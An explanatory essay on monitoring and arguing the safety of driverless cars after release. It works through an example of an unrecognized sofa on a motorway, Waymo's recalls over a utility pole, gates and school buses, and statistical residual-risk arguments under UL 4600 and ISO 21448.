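Under both standards, the developer should keep checking its safety argument after release. UL 4600 covers this with *safety performance indicators* (SPIs), which are measurements of whether a claim in the safety case still holds. ISO 21448 covers it in clause 13, on the operation phase. If a car hits a fallen sofa, for example, the developer should change the car, the argument or both.

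### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600 defines a safety performance indicator (SPI) broadly, as a performance metric specifically related to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) propose a narrower definition, because people may be tempted to apply the label to measures such as smooth cornering, which passengers enjoy but which may be unrelated to crashes. In their definition, an SPI combines a measured value with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument.

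A miss rate of 1% for one camera is therefore not yet an SPI. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives, and the developer has to work that out before setting a threshold.

*Leading* indicators can give a warning before anyone comes to harm, while *lagging* ones count collisions and other bad outcomes. For the sofa, a developer might choose these:

| | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
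|---|---|---|
| Claim | The camera software misses at most 1 in 20 solid objects in the lane | The car hits at most 1 in 400 solid objects in the lane |
| Measurement | Share of objects reported by the lidar that the camera software misses | Collisions with solid objects per kilometre |
| Threshold | 5% | One per 400 million km |

Both columns build on the earlier invented figures, in which a car meets one such object per million kilometres. A fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year would meet about 100 of them a year, or 25 in roughly three months. If the camera software missed one in five, it would miss about five of those 25. Software that met the claim would miss five or more of 25 less than 1% of the time, so the developer would have good reason to act.

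The lagging indicator is much slower. A fleet at the limit would hit one object every four years on average and have a 22% chance of hitting at least one in its first year. A single collision therefore does not show that the rate is too high. Two in the first year (about a 3% chance) would be much stronger evidence.

Koopman and Kane make the same point about a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. Only the history of the whole fleet can show whether an incident was the one the budget allows or part of a trend. This is also why an SPI differs from a safety monitor that shuts a vehicle down, since an individual car may be unable to do anything about a violation.

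*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives further examples, including time spent too close to the vehicle ahead, maintenance errors and how often several sensors fail together. The last is important in the sofa example because the leading indicator's limit of one miss in 20 is based on the assumption that the camera and the lidar miss different objects.

### Clause 13 and the way back

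In ISO's free table of contents for the 2022 edition, clause 13 covers topics for observation, then a process for evaluating and resolving issues. For unrecognized objects, it would make sense to observe collisions, late braking, disagreements between sensors and changes in what people transport or leave on the road.

To evaluate an issue, the developer has to ask whether the new information changes the estimated risk and whether that risk still meets the acceptance criterion. The tasks of the earlier clauses suggest where the result would go:

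| What the event reveals | Where the developer would return |
|---|---|
| A hazardous behaviour that nobody had listed | Clause 6, hazards |
| A new triggering condition for a listed behaviour, such as the sofa | Clause 7, triggering conditions |
| A need to change the design or restrict its use | Clause 8, then clause 5 |
| An object missing from the tests | Clause 10, known scenarios |
| More hazardous events than the test drives suggested | Clause 11, unknown scenarios |

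The two approaches can treat the same collision differently. A single collision with a sofa in the first year would leave the lagging indicator inconclusive, but it would still count as a new triggering condition under ISO 21448. A developer that relied only on its thresholds might wait for a second collision before acting. But a threshold set before release is harder to explain away than an evaluation that begins after the crash, when the company has an interest in finding the risk acceptable.

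### One sofa through the loop

Suppose a driverless car clips the corner of a sofa on an unlit motorway and injures nobody. The jolt makes the car save its recent sensor data and send them to the developer. During triage, the developer should rate the event by what could have happened, a full impact at 100 km/h. Koopman argues that "getting lucky doesn't scale", so a potentially severe event is a safety issue even if it causes no harm.

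Engineers then replay the data and find that the classifier labelled the sofa as background and that the black fabric returned too few lidar points for the separate obstacle check. They should also ask why the training data contained no furniture. Fratrik and Nneji write that the root cause of an SPI alert may lie in places such as testing, operations, procedures and training data. If the image-labelling instructions left out furniture, they probably left out other objects too, such as ladders.

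A fix takes time, so the developer has to decide what the cars may do until it is ready. If the cars never detect a sofa on the road, keeping them off unlit motorways at night would be more effective than capping their speed.

The engineers retrain the network and make the lidar check more sensitive. They then test the new version on the recorded collision and on other dark, low objects not used in training. Finally, they check it on the road. If the cars had been hitting objects once per 10 million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive 30 million kilometres without a hit to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. At 100 million kilometres a year, this would take about 16 weeks.

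The safety case also needs an update, because its claim that the lidar detects every solid object higher than 15 cm was false. Adding "sofa" to the hazard log would not correct that claim. The developer has to restate what the lidar can detect, at what distance and on what kind of surface, and check which other claims depended on the old version.

### Misses that leave no record

The loop started only because the car touched the sofa. If the sofa had been a metre further to the side, the car would have passed it at full speed and recorded an ordinary trip. A fleet can't upload everything its sensors record, so the cars save data when something notable happens, such as hard braking or a jolt. An object that perception misses causes neither until the car hits it.

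Another sensor can reveal the miss if it detected the object. The leading indicator above works this way, using lidar to check the camera software. The indicator can't count objects that both missed, which are the ones the car is most likely to hit.

Later review can find some of these. Software at the developer's premises can use more time and computing power than the car, as well as images recorded later in the drive. A sofa that is a faint smudge at 100 metres may be obvious at 10, and the software can trace it back through the earlier images to find when the car should have detected it. This requires saved recordings, so the developer would have to keep a random sample of uneventful driving. If the fleet meets 100 objects a year and the developer reviews 1% of its mileage, the developer can expect to find one. That 1% is about a million kilometres, or 10,000 hours of driving at 100 km/h.

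A car can also learn to flag objects that match none of its ordinary classes. *UNCOVER* (2024) describes a detector with an extra class for such objects, trained on driving data mixed with images from other fields. A final step uses depth information to remove false alarms, especially for close objects. The paper reports that the detector finds a high share of unknown objects and runs in real time. The fleet could use such a class to select images of the sofa to save, but only when the detector had found something there.

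*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, addresses a different kind of surprise. It defines *unknown unknowns* as situations that arise in service, were absent from development and testing, and come from a change in how the system behaves over time, while individual measurements still look normal. Most detectors for such data look for unusual values, so they are poorly suited to detecting these changes.

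Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks whose training data contain ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, while the test data contain both. Existing methods did much worse once the researchers removed two common scoring aids. One aid uses the correct answers to turn misses into hits, typically by crediting a method with a whole anomalous stretch if it flagged a single moment of it. The other tunes the alarm threshold on the test data. With both aids, even untrained methods could match or beat the established ones.

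Their own method derives a compact mathematical model of the system's behaviour from the data and checks whether new data fit it. It outperformed the others on all eight benchmarks and on six further real-world data sets, without either aid. This is encouraging for detecting faults in motion and control, but it is little evidence that the method would detect the sofa. The method works on series of measurements, and a car approaching an object it has not registered moves exactly as it would on an empty road. The finding about scoring is more widely useful, because data from a fleet in service have no labels showing which are anomalous. Any developer choosing an anomaly detector should ask whether its published results depended on such labels.

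That leaves people outside the company, who need no access to the car's software and notice what the car did regardless of what its log contains. Their reports are uneven, though. Cameras on a school bus may record every vehicle that passes it, but a sofa on a motorway is seen only by passing drivers and the crew that clears it away.

### Three recalls by Waymo

Waymo's recall filings allow a rough test of the loop on real events. They are the company's own account and mention neither standard, so they can't show whether following one would have helped. They do give dates:

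| | Utility pole | Gates and chains | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the filing | 21 May 2024 | 4 December 2022 | 22 September 2025 |
| Fix on all cars | 6 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 17 November 2025 |
| Time between them | 16 days | Almost 25 months | 8 weeks |
| Events in the filing | 1 collision | 16 collisions | 12 citations |
| Vehicles | 672 | 1,212 | 3,067 |
| Recurrence | None in the filing | One collision while the fix was being rolled out | Yes, repeatedly |

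The pole crash is the case most like the sofa example. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score", which presumably means it predicted little damage from hitting it. The crash also required three other conditions: the map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing nearby made the car keep away. Waymo changed both the software and the map, so either fix could help if the other failed.

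A committee began the analysis the day after the crash, and the whole fleet had both remedies about two weeks later. This was fast, but the affected software dated back to March 2022, and it took a collision to expose the weakness. Waymo submitted the filing only four days after completing the fix, so the absence of a reported recurrence is weak evidence that the fix worked.

The gates and chains took far longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that the agency had asked about and nine more that Waymo reported, none with injuries. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected or responded to the barriers. It says it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. If so, the delay came from developing a remedy rather than from finding the problem, and the cars kept hitting barriers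 in the meantime.

The last listed collision happened on 11 December 2024, five weeks after Waymo released the new software and 15 days before every car had it. The filing does not give that car's software version, so it is unclear whether the update failed to prevent the collision or had not yet been installed. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. The recall followed in May 2025, more than four months after every car had the update, so recall dates are a poor measure of how fast a company reacts.

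### The school buses

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. The software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 was meant to improve how the software predicted what others would do, but it could also cause this feature to wrongly treat the car as blocking the bus.

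Waymo's monitoring partly worked here. It detected the 22 September event, which led to no citation, and in October engineers found the cause while analysing an increased rate of such events. This is close to how a lagging SPI should work. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule.

The dates before that are less certain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases the city's schools had counted since May. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo described an "increased" rate, which also suggests that its cars had passed buses before. Counted from May, the fix took about six months, not eight weeks.

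The fix did not end the violations. The Austin school district's letter of 20 November cited 19 incidents, and CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Koopman cites the same district's unsuccessful attempt to help train the cars.

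One of the January cases shows how the behaviour can continue even when a fix works. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that the Waymo car stopped for the bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. This cause was different from the one in the recall, so a developer that checked only whether the diagnosed defect was gone could have declared success. An SPI tied to the claim "the car stays stopped for a school bus", measured as illegal passes per encounter, would have counted passes from either cause.

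In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the agency's finding that most of the incidents happened after the fix, and Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The finding does not establish that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. Even if the rate had fallen by half, most incidents could still have come afterwards. Judging the fix requires the number of incidents and bus encounters in each period, but NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the agency's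 filing.

### Restricting the cars while they learn

In its November letter, the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating there while students were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, according to the district's account reported by CBS News. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation.

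Waymo has restricted its cars in other cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall (2026), Waymo had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps by 20 April 2026, while the final remedy was still in development. Waymo also restricted motorway driving after its cars drove at speed into motorway construction zones.

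A restriction protects people only until the company lifts it. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo resumed motorway service in the summer of 2026. In November, California barred its cars from the state's motorways after three entered closed construction zones in Burlingame. Waymo then stopped motorway service nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed another recall, again without a finished remedy.

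Supporters of robotaxis often argue that such incidents have to be accepted for the cars to improve, and that the cars save lives in the meantime. There is evidence for the second claim. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives Waymo's figures of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers, and notes that two independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer. Taking them off the road could put more people in human-driven cars. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and in the NTSB's account, five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January.

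Koopman's 2021 slides list feedback from the road among the grounds for trusting a driverless car, alongside careful engineering, feasible testing and a strong safety culture. He concedes that collecting data and fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough when fleets were small, as in the early days of aviation. But he wants companies to fix a dangerous condition the first time they meet it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story, and to look for others that have not yet happened.

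Koopman has the better argument about the school buses. A good average record is a reason to keep the fleet running, but a weak reason to reject a restriction limited to one district and a few hours a day. If students get on and off buses for four hours each weekday, the restriction would have covered about 12% of the week. Waymo had already decided on 30 October that the behaviour needed an urgent fix, and at least one of the 12 citations came after that. The comparison with human drivers could still favour Waymo, but only if it published the rates at which its cars and human drivers pass the stopped buses they encounter.

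His rule also seems right for the sofa, even though the statistical budget may allow for one collision. A human driver who overlooks a sofa reveals little about other drivers, but if one car's software labels a sofa as background, every car with the same software version and sensors will probably do the same in similar conditions. With 3,067 such cars on the road, as in the school bus recall, the developer has good reason to restrict them after the first collision, at least until it knows why the car missed the sofa.

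## What would a residual-risk argument for unrecognized objects look like?

For the best argument available under the two standards, the developer multiplies how often the car meets an unrecognized object in its lane by the share of those objects it mishandles. If the product is below the limit, the developer can argue that the risk is acceptable without having listed every object. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) proposed the calculation, and ISO adopted it in an annex to ISO 21448, according to Betschinske and colleagues.

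Under UL 4600, the developer presents this calculation and defends its assumptions in a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes a similar structure, in which the developer defines acceptance criteria, argues that the car meets them in known and unknown scenarios, and uses road data to show that it continues to meet them.

In the sofa example, the main claim might be that the car fails to stop for or steer around an unrecognized object in its motorway lane at most once per 10 million kilometres. Four narrower claims would support it:

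| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Such objects are rare | A log of ten objects in 10 million km | The count is measured and the rate is bounded |
| The car avoids most of them without classifying them | 50 encounters without a failure | Bounded, but only if the sample is fair, which is judged |
| The car slows down or asks for help when unsure | Tests of the car and its remote assistants | Judged |
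| The developer finds and fixes what slips through | A monitoring plan, then data from the road | Judged at release, measured later |

Here, "measured" means that someone counted it, "bounded" means that the data give a statistical upper limit, and "judged" means that it rests on engineers' reasoning.

### From ten objects to 50 encounters

Ten objects in 10 million kilometres give an estimated rate of one per million kilometres, but the true rate may be higher, with a 95% upper bound of 1.7. The limit allows 0.1 failures per million kilometres, so the car may mishandle at most 0.1/1.7, or 5.9%, of the objects. A car that mishandled 5.9% would get through 50 encounters without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time. Fifty successes therefore show with 95% confidence that the true share is lower. Since each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the joint confidence is at least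 90%.

To show the same thing by driving alone, the fleet would have to cover 23 million kilometres without a failure. The reduction in driving is modest at first, because the fleet still drives 10 million kilometres to log the objects. It grows with every software update, because new software does not change what falls off trucks, so the developer can keep the count and repeat only the encounters. Vaicenavicius and colleagues draw the argument as a tree with separate branches for the road and the detector, so that developers can reuse either branch.

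Even a good car, one that mishandles one object in 100, has only a 61% chance of passing the 50-encounter test. If the test is instead set in advance at 79 encounters with one failure allowed, the chance rises to 81%. Vaicenavicius and colleagues allow for this in their example, which has a limit of one collision per million kilometres. They calculate that if the object rate and the miss rate are both half of what the developer has to prove, about 16,000 detection samples and 26,500 kilometres of road data give at least an 80% chance of success on each part.

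The limit in the worked example is also lenient. With the earlier invented figure of one death per 50 such collisions, it would allow one death per 500 million kilometres, twice the European Union's indicative rate for the whole vehicle at motorway speed. A limit of one failure per 400 million kilometres would require about 2,000 encounters instead of 50.

### Avoiding an object without knowing what it is

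A car with no object class for furniture can still brake for a sofa if part of its software treats everything solid as an obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a safety system that puts a protective box around each object and ignores its type. This is simpler than the main system's task of predicting how cars, bicycles and pedestrians will move. They accept that people might intuitively trust the simpler system more, but think it would be hard to show with current methods that it deserves this trust.

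The 50 encounters should test whether the car avoids the object, not only whether it detects it. A test that counted only detections would have recorded a success for the Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. The car's radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never established a path for her.

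The developer should also count each approach to an object once, however many camera images it produces. Suppose the detector misses a sofa in 10% of images, and detecting it in any one of five images would trigger the brakes in time. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the sofa in all five images only once in 100,000 approaches. But if black fabric caused the first miss, it will probably cause the next four. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the misses occur together and the detector fails to detect the sofa in time in up to 10% of approaches.

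The example treats unnecessary braking as harmless because there is no other traffic. On a real motorway, unnecessary braking would need its own limit and argument.

### Fifty objects that nobody has listed

As in other track tests, the choice of objects is the weakest part of the argument. The 50 objects have to be a fair sample of what the cars will meet, but engineers tend to choose things they can think of.

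Suppose one in five objects on the road is flat and dark, like a wet tarpaulin, and the car fails to detect all of these but avoids everything else. If it meets one object per million kilometres, it fails once per 5 million kilometres, twice as often as the limit allows. If the engineers test only sofas, mattresses and crates, the car still passes all 50 encounters. A random sample of 50 objects from the road would include no flat, dark ones only about once in 70,000 samples.

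Testing each of the ten logged objects five times does not solve this problem. If the car either always or never avoids a particular object, repeating the test adds no information. Avoiding all ten objects would show with 95% confidence only that the car mishandles at most 26% of objects, which would allow one failure per 2.3 million kilometres. If the ten objects were all of different kinds, the Good-Turing estimate would also be 10/10, so the next object would probably be of a new kind.

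It would be better for someone other than the developer to choose the objects. An assessor could take 50 entries at random from a motorway agency's records of objects its crews had removed from the road. The test team would then place similar objects on a track, also choosing their position, the light and the weather at random. The developer's engineers would not see the list beforehand. The test could then include objects that nobody at the company had thought of, such as a sofa.

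This sample would still have gaps. Crews may not record an object that traffic breaks up or the wind blows away, and their records can't include kinds of objects that don't exist yet. The developer also needs a new sample after training the car on its failures. Vaicenavicius and colleagues concede that for opaque systems, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a "perfect storm" of unfortunate conditions.

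### A log that does not depend on the car

The count of ten objects is also unreliable if the car's own perception system produces it. Suppose the fleet meets 20 objects in 10 million kilometres. The cars detect and avoid ten but miss the other ten, which the safety drivers steer around. A log that relies on the perception software would contain ten objects and no failures. But the cars would have failed once per million kilometres, ten times as often as the limit allows.

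Vaicenavicius and colleagues rule out selecting test data by what the sensors report, such as by using only moments when the car estimates that an obstacle is close. They allow the object count to come from a different source than the detection tests, such as public data for the area where the car will drive.

People could review recordings, but watching 10 million kilometres recorded at 100 km/h would take 100,000 hours at normal speed. Road-crew records are cheaper, but the developer has to convert the number of objects removed into the number a car would meet, which depends on how long each object lies in the lane. If crews remove one object a month from every 1,000 kilometres of lane, and each has been there for about 43 minutes (a thousandth of a month), a car meets one object per million kilometres on average. If the objects lie there twice as long, it meets twice as many. Crews usually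 know when they removed an object but may have to guess when it fell, so the developer should use a high estimate of how long it was there.

### Two channels that miss the same sofa

Developers often argue that a second channel, such as lidar, should catch what the camera misses. Betschinske and colleagues report that an annex to ISO 21448 lets developers use this redundancy to set easier targets for each channel, provided the channels share no causes of failure.

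Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for what happens when they do share some. If each channel misses a small share *p* of objects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), then

share that both miss ≈ ρ · *p* + *p*²

For two channels that each miss 1% of objects, this gives:

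| How the misses are related | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% |
| A tenth of one channel's misses are shared | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | About 0.6% |
| Identical | 1% |

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognize handwritten letters or pictures of animals and machines. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when they learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. Giving the networks different designs barely changed the correlation. The team could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but each network then performed worse.

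Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. They caution that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The networks were also small and date from 2021, so 0.6 is a warning about shared errors, not an estimate for a real car.

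Physical differences between sensors are a reason to expect lower correlation. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that light determines what a camera records but should not affect lidar. For a given scene and atmosphere, the remaining random disturbances in the two sensors should be almost independent. But the scene can still be difficult for both, as with the low black sofa at night.

Assuming that the channels fail independently can greatly reduce the testing needed, especially under the stricter limit of one failure per 400 million kilometres. That limit allows the car to mishandle about 0.15% of objects, which takes about 2,000 encounters to show. If the channels were independent, each could miss 3.8%, and 95 encounters per channel would be enough. But if their failures had a correlation of 0.6, both channels would miss the same object about 2.4% of the time, 16 times the permitted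 rate.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Bloomfield and Rushby also find no feasible way to validate independence, and call the multiplication of failure rates "naive". They still expect systems with diverse components to be generally more reliable. They suggest combining a main driving system, a different AI system that watches for danger, and simple emergency braking as a last resort, similar to the arrangement in nuclear plants. The second system should at least make the harsh emergency stops less frequent.

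In the worked argument, the developer can test the complete car instead of assuming that the camera and lidar miss objects independently. If both miss an object, the car fails the encounter, so the test result includes shared misses. Redundancy is then a good reason to expect the car to pass, but it doesn't reduce the number of encounters needed.

### When the car is unsure

The third claim is that the car slows down or asks a remote assistant for help when it is unsure. Slowing down is the more useful response to a sofa because it shortens the braking distance.

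Koopman names four conditions for remote assistance, the first being that the car must recognize when it needs help. He warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, a problem that remains far from solved. A car that confidently classifies the sofa as background has no reason to slow down or request help.

A second network is not necessarily a good check on the first one's confidence. When Gottschalk and colleagues grouped the test images by both networks' confidence, the two networks' errors coincided almost perfectly in the most confident groups. Those groups probably contained few errors, but neither network would have flagged those errors.

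Koopman's second condition is that the assistant understands the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the call. After the car has stopped near a broken sofa, for example, the assistant would need to know whether any of it is under the wheels. The third condition is that the assistant has the time and the controls to resolve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. At 100 km/h, a car 100 metres from the sofa reaches it in 3.6 seconds, so remote help comes too late to prevent the first impact. Once the car has stopped, the assistant can help it drive around the sofa.

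Koopman's fourth condition is that mistakes by assistants have to be rare enough, because the car usually can't correct them. In the school bus case of January 2026, the car passed the bus because the assistant gave it a wrong answer. Koopman recommends training, qualification and monitoring. He also wants companies to have enough assistants to handle a surge in requests, for example during a power outage.

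A developer could measure parts of this claim, such as how often the car requests help when it meets objects from a random sample. But the developer should not lower the object failure rate in the calculation to credit remote assistance, because UL 4600 does not cover credit for remote supervision and the most dangerous misses would never lead to a call. If the car slows down on its own during the 50 encounters, the results already include that benefit.

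### What developers publish

Waymo, Aurora and Kodiak have all described how they argue for safety, but their public accounts do not provide the figures needed for the worked argument.

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo claims that monitoring after approval shows whether the cars meet the metrics used to approve them, and that it acts quickly on safety problems. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), which summarizes Waymo's later framework, Waymo sets acceptance criteria for several layers of hazards and assesses the credibility of its own safety case. It treats safety at release as an acceptable prediction and gains confidence in that prediction as the cars drive. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but outsiders would need to see the actual predictions to check them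 against events on the road.

The main public evidence for Aurora is Edge Case's review of its safety case. Edge Case judged the argument "well-structured," but the public cannot learn from that verdict how often Aurora's trucks fail to avoid debris.

Kodiak, another developer of self-driving trucks, comes closest to giving a worked argument. Smith explains in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, an article on the company's website, that Kodiak estimates how often a truck meets a scenario, how likely it is to collide and how severe the collision would be. Smith adds that missing evidence counts against the truck in this calculation. This rule is sensible for unrecognized objects because it stops the company from treating a lack of data as a lack of risk. The article does not give the resulting risk estimates.

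Kodiak also uses a simulation tool called BreakPoint, which adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving system and searches for errors that cause a collision. For example, it found that perception could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Smith claims that the tool found this problem in minutes and estimates that it would occur once in tens of thousands of miles of driving.

This approach helps with objects nobody has catalogued, because engineers can simulate the effect of an object missing from the object list for two seconds without knowing whether it is a sofa or a ladder. The tool can help them find which errors the truck can tolerate. But to estimate how often real objects cause those errors, Kodiak would still need data from real sensors and a fair sample of objects. The published example is also much more common than the failures in the worked argument, whose limit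 is one per 10 million kilometres.

### Releasing a car without statistical proof

If the limits are strict, a developer may be unable to gather enough evidence before release. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that the developer may still release the car on certain conditions. They start from the problem that large-scale driving is hard to justify because of uncertainty that only large-scale driving can remove.

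This approach requires the developer to show that the *expected* risk is acceptable, even if the range of uncertainty includes unacceptable values. Suppose the limit is one failure per 20 million kilometres. The ten logged objects and 50 successful encounters support only a bound of one per 10 million, so the statistical argument fails. If engineers have good reason to expect the car to mishandle one object in 50, and it meets one object per million kilometres, the expected rate is one failure per 50 million kilometres. That would meet the limit, but the estimate depends on the engineers' judgement.

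Koopman and Wagner attach four conditions:

- The developer must do as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable.
- It must follow rigorous engineering practices, including established standards for conventional software.
- It must monitor the cars after release, investigate every incident and near miss, and fix problems without waiting for a pattern of crashes.
- It needs a strong and transparent safety culture.

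They illustrate the need for monitoring with a developer that has simulated 10 billion miles, collected 100 million miles of road data and driven 10 million test miles. Even this would leave much of a heavy tail of rare events unseen, and those events could together make the car less safe than a human driver.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related method for conventional systems. Only a few copies of a new system are in use at first, so the developer needs confidence only in their first year of operation. Experience from that year can then justify a larger fleet in the next. With strong prior evidence that the system contains no dangerous faults, failure-free operation can justify a forecast about ten times as long as the test. Without such evidence, the odds of completing an equally long period without a failure are only about even. They warn that the tenfold forecast may not apply to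 systems based on machine learning. Starting with a small fleet still makes sense for those systems, because fewer cars expose fewer people if the estimate is wrong.

The main objection to positive trust balance is that other road users bear part of the uncertainty without having agreed to it. The usual reply, that delaying deployment also leads to deaths, is reasonable when there is good evidence for the expected level of safety. It is much weaker for unrecognized objects if engineers chose the test objects themselves, because their safety estimate may then omit the same objects they overlooked in the design.

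The four conditions, especially safety culture, are also hard for outsiders to check. Both authors worked for Edge Case Research, so they had a professional interest in an approach that depends on safety cases. Koopman has since become more doubtful, writing in 2026 that reducing the remaining risk from new edge cases to a level people would accept is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

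A developer could make the monitoring condition more credible by publishing a stopping rule before release. The original limit of one failure per 10 million kilometres allows a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year an average of ten failures a year, or 2.5 every three months. At that rate, the chance of seven or more failures in the first three months is about 1.4%, so the developer could commit to withdrawing the cars from motorways if that many occurred. It would still need an independent way to detect misses that leave no record in the car.
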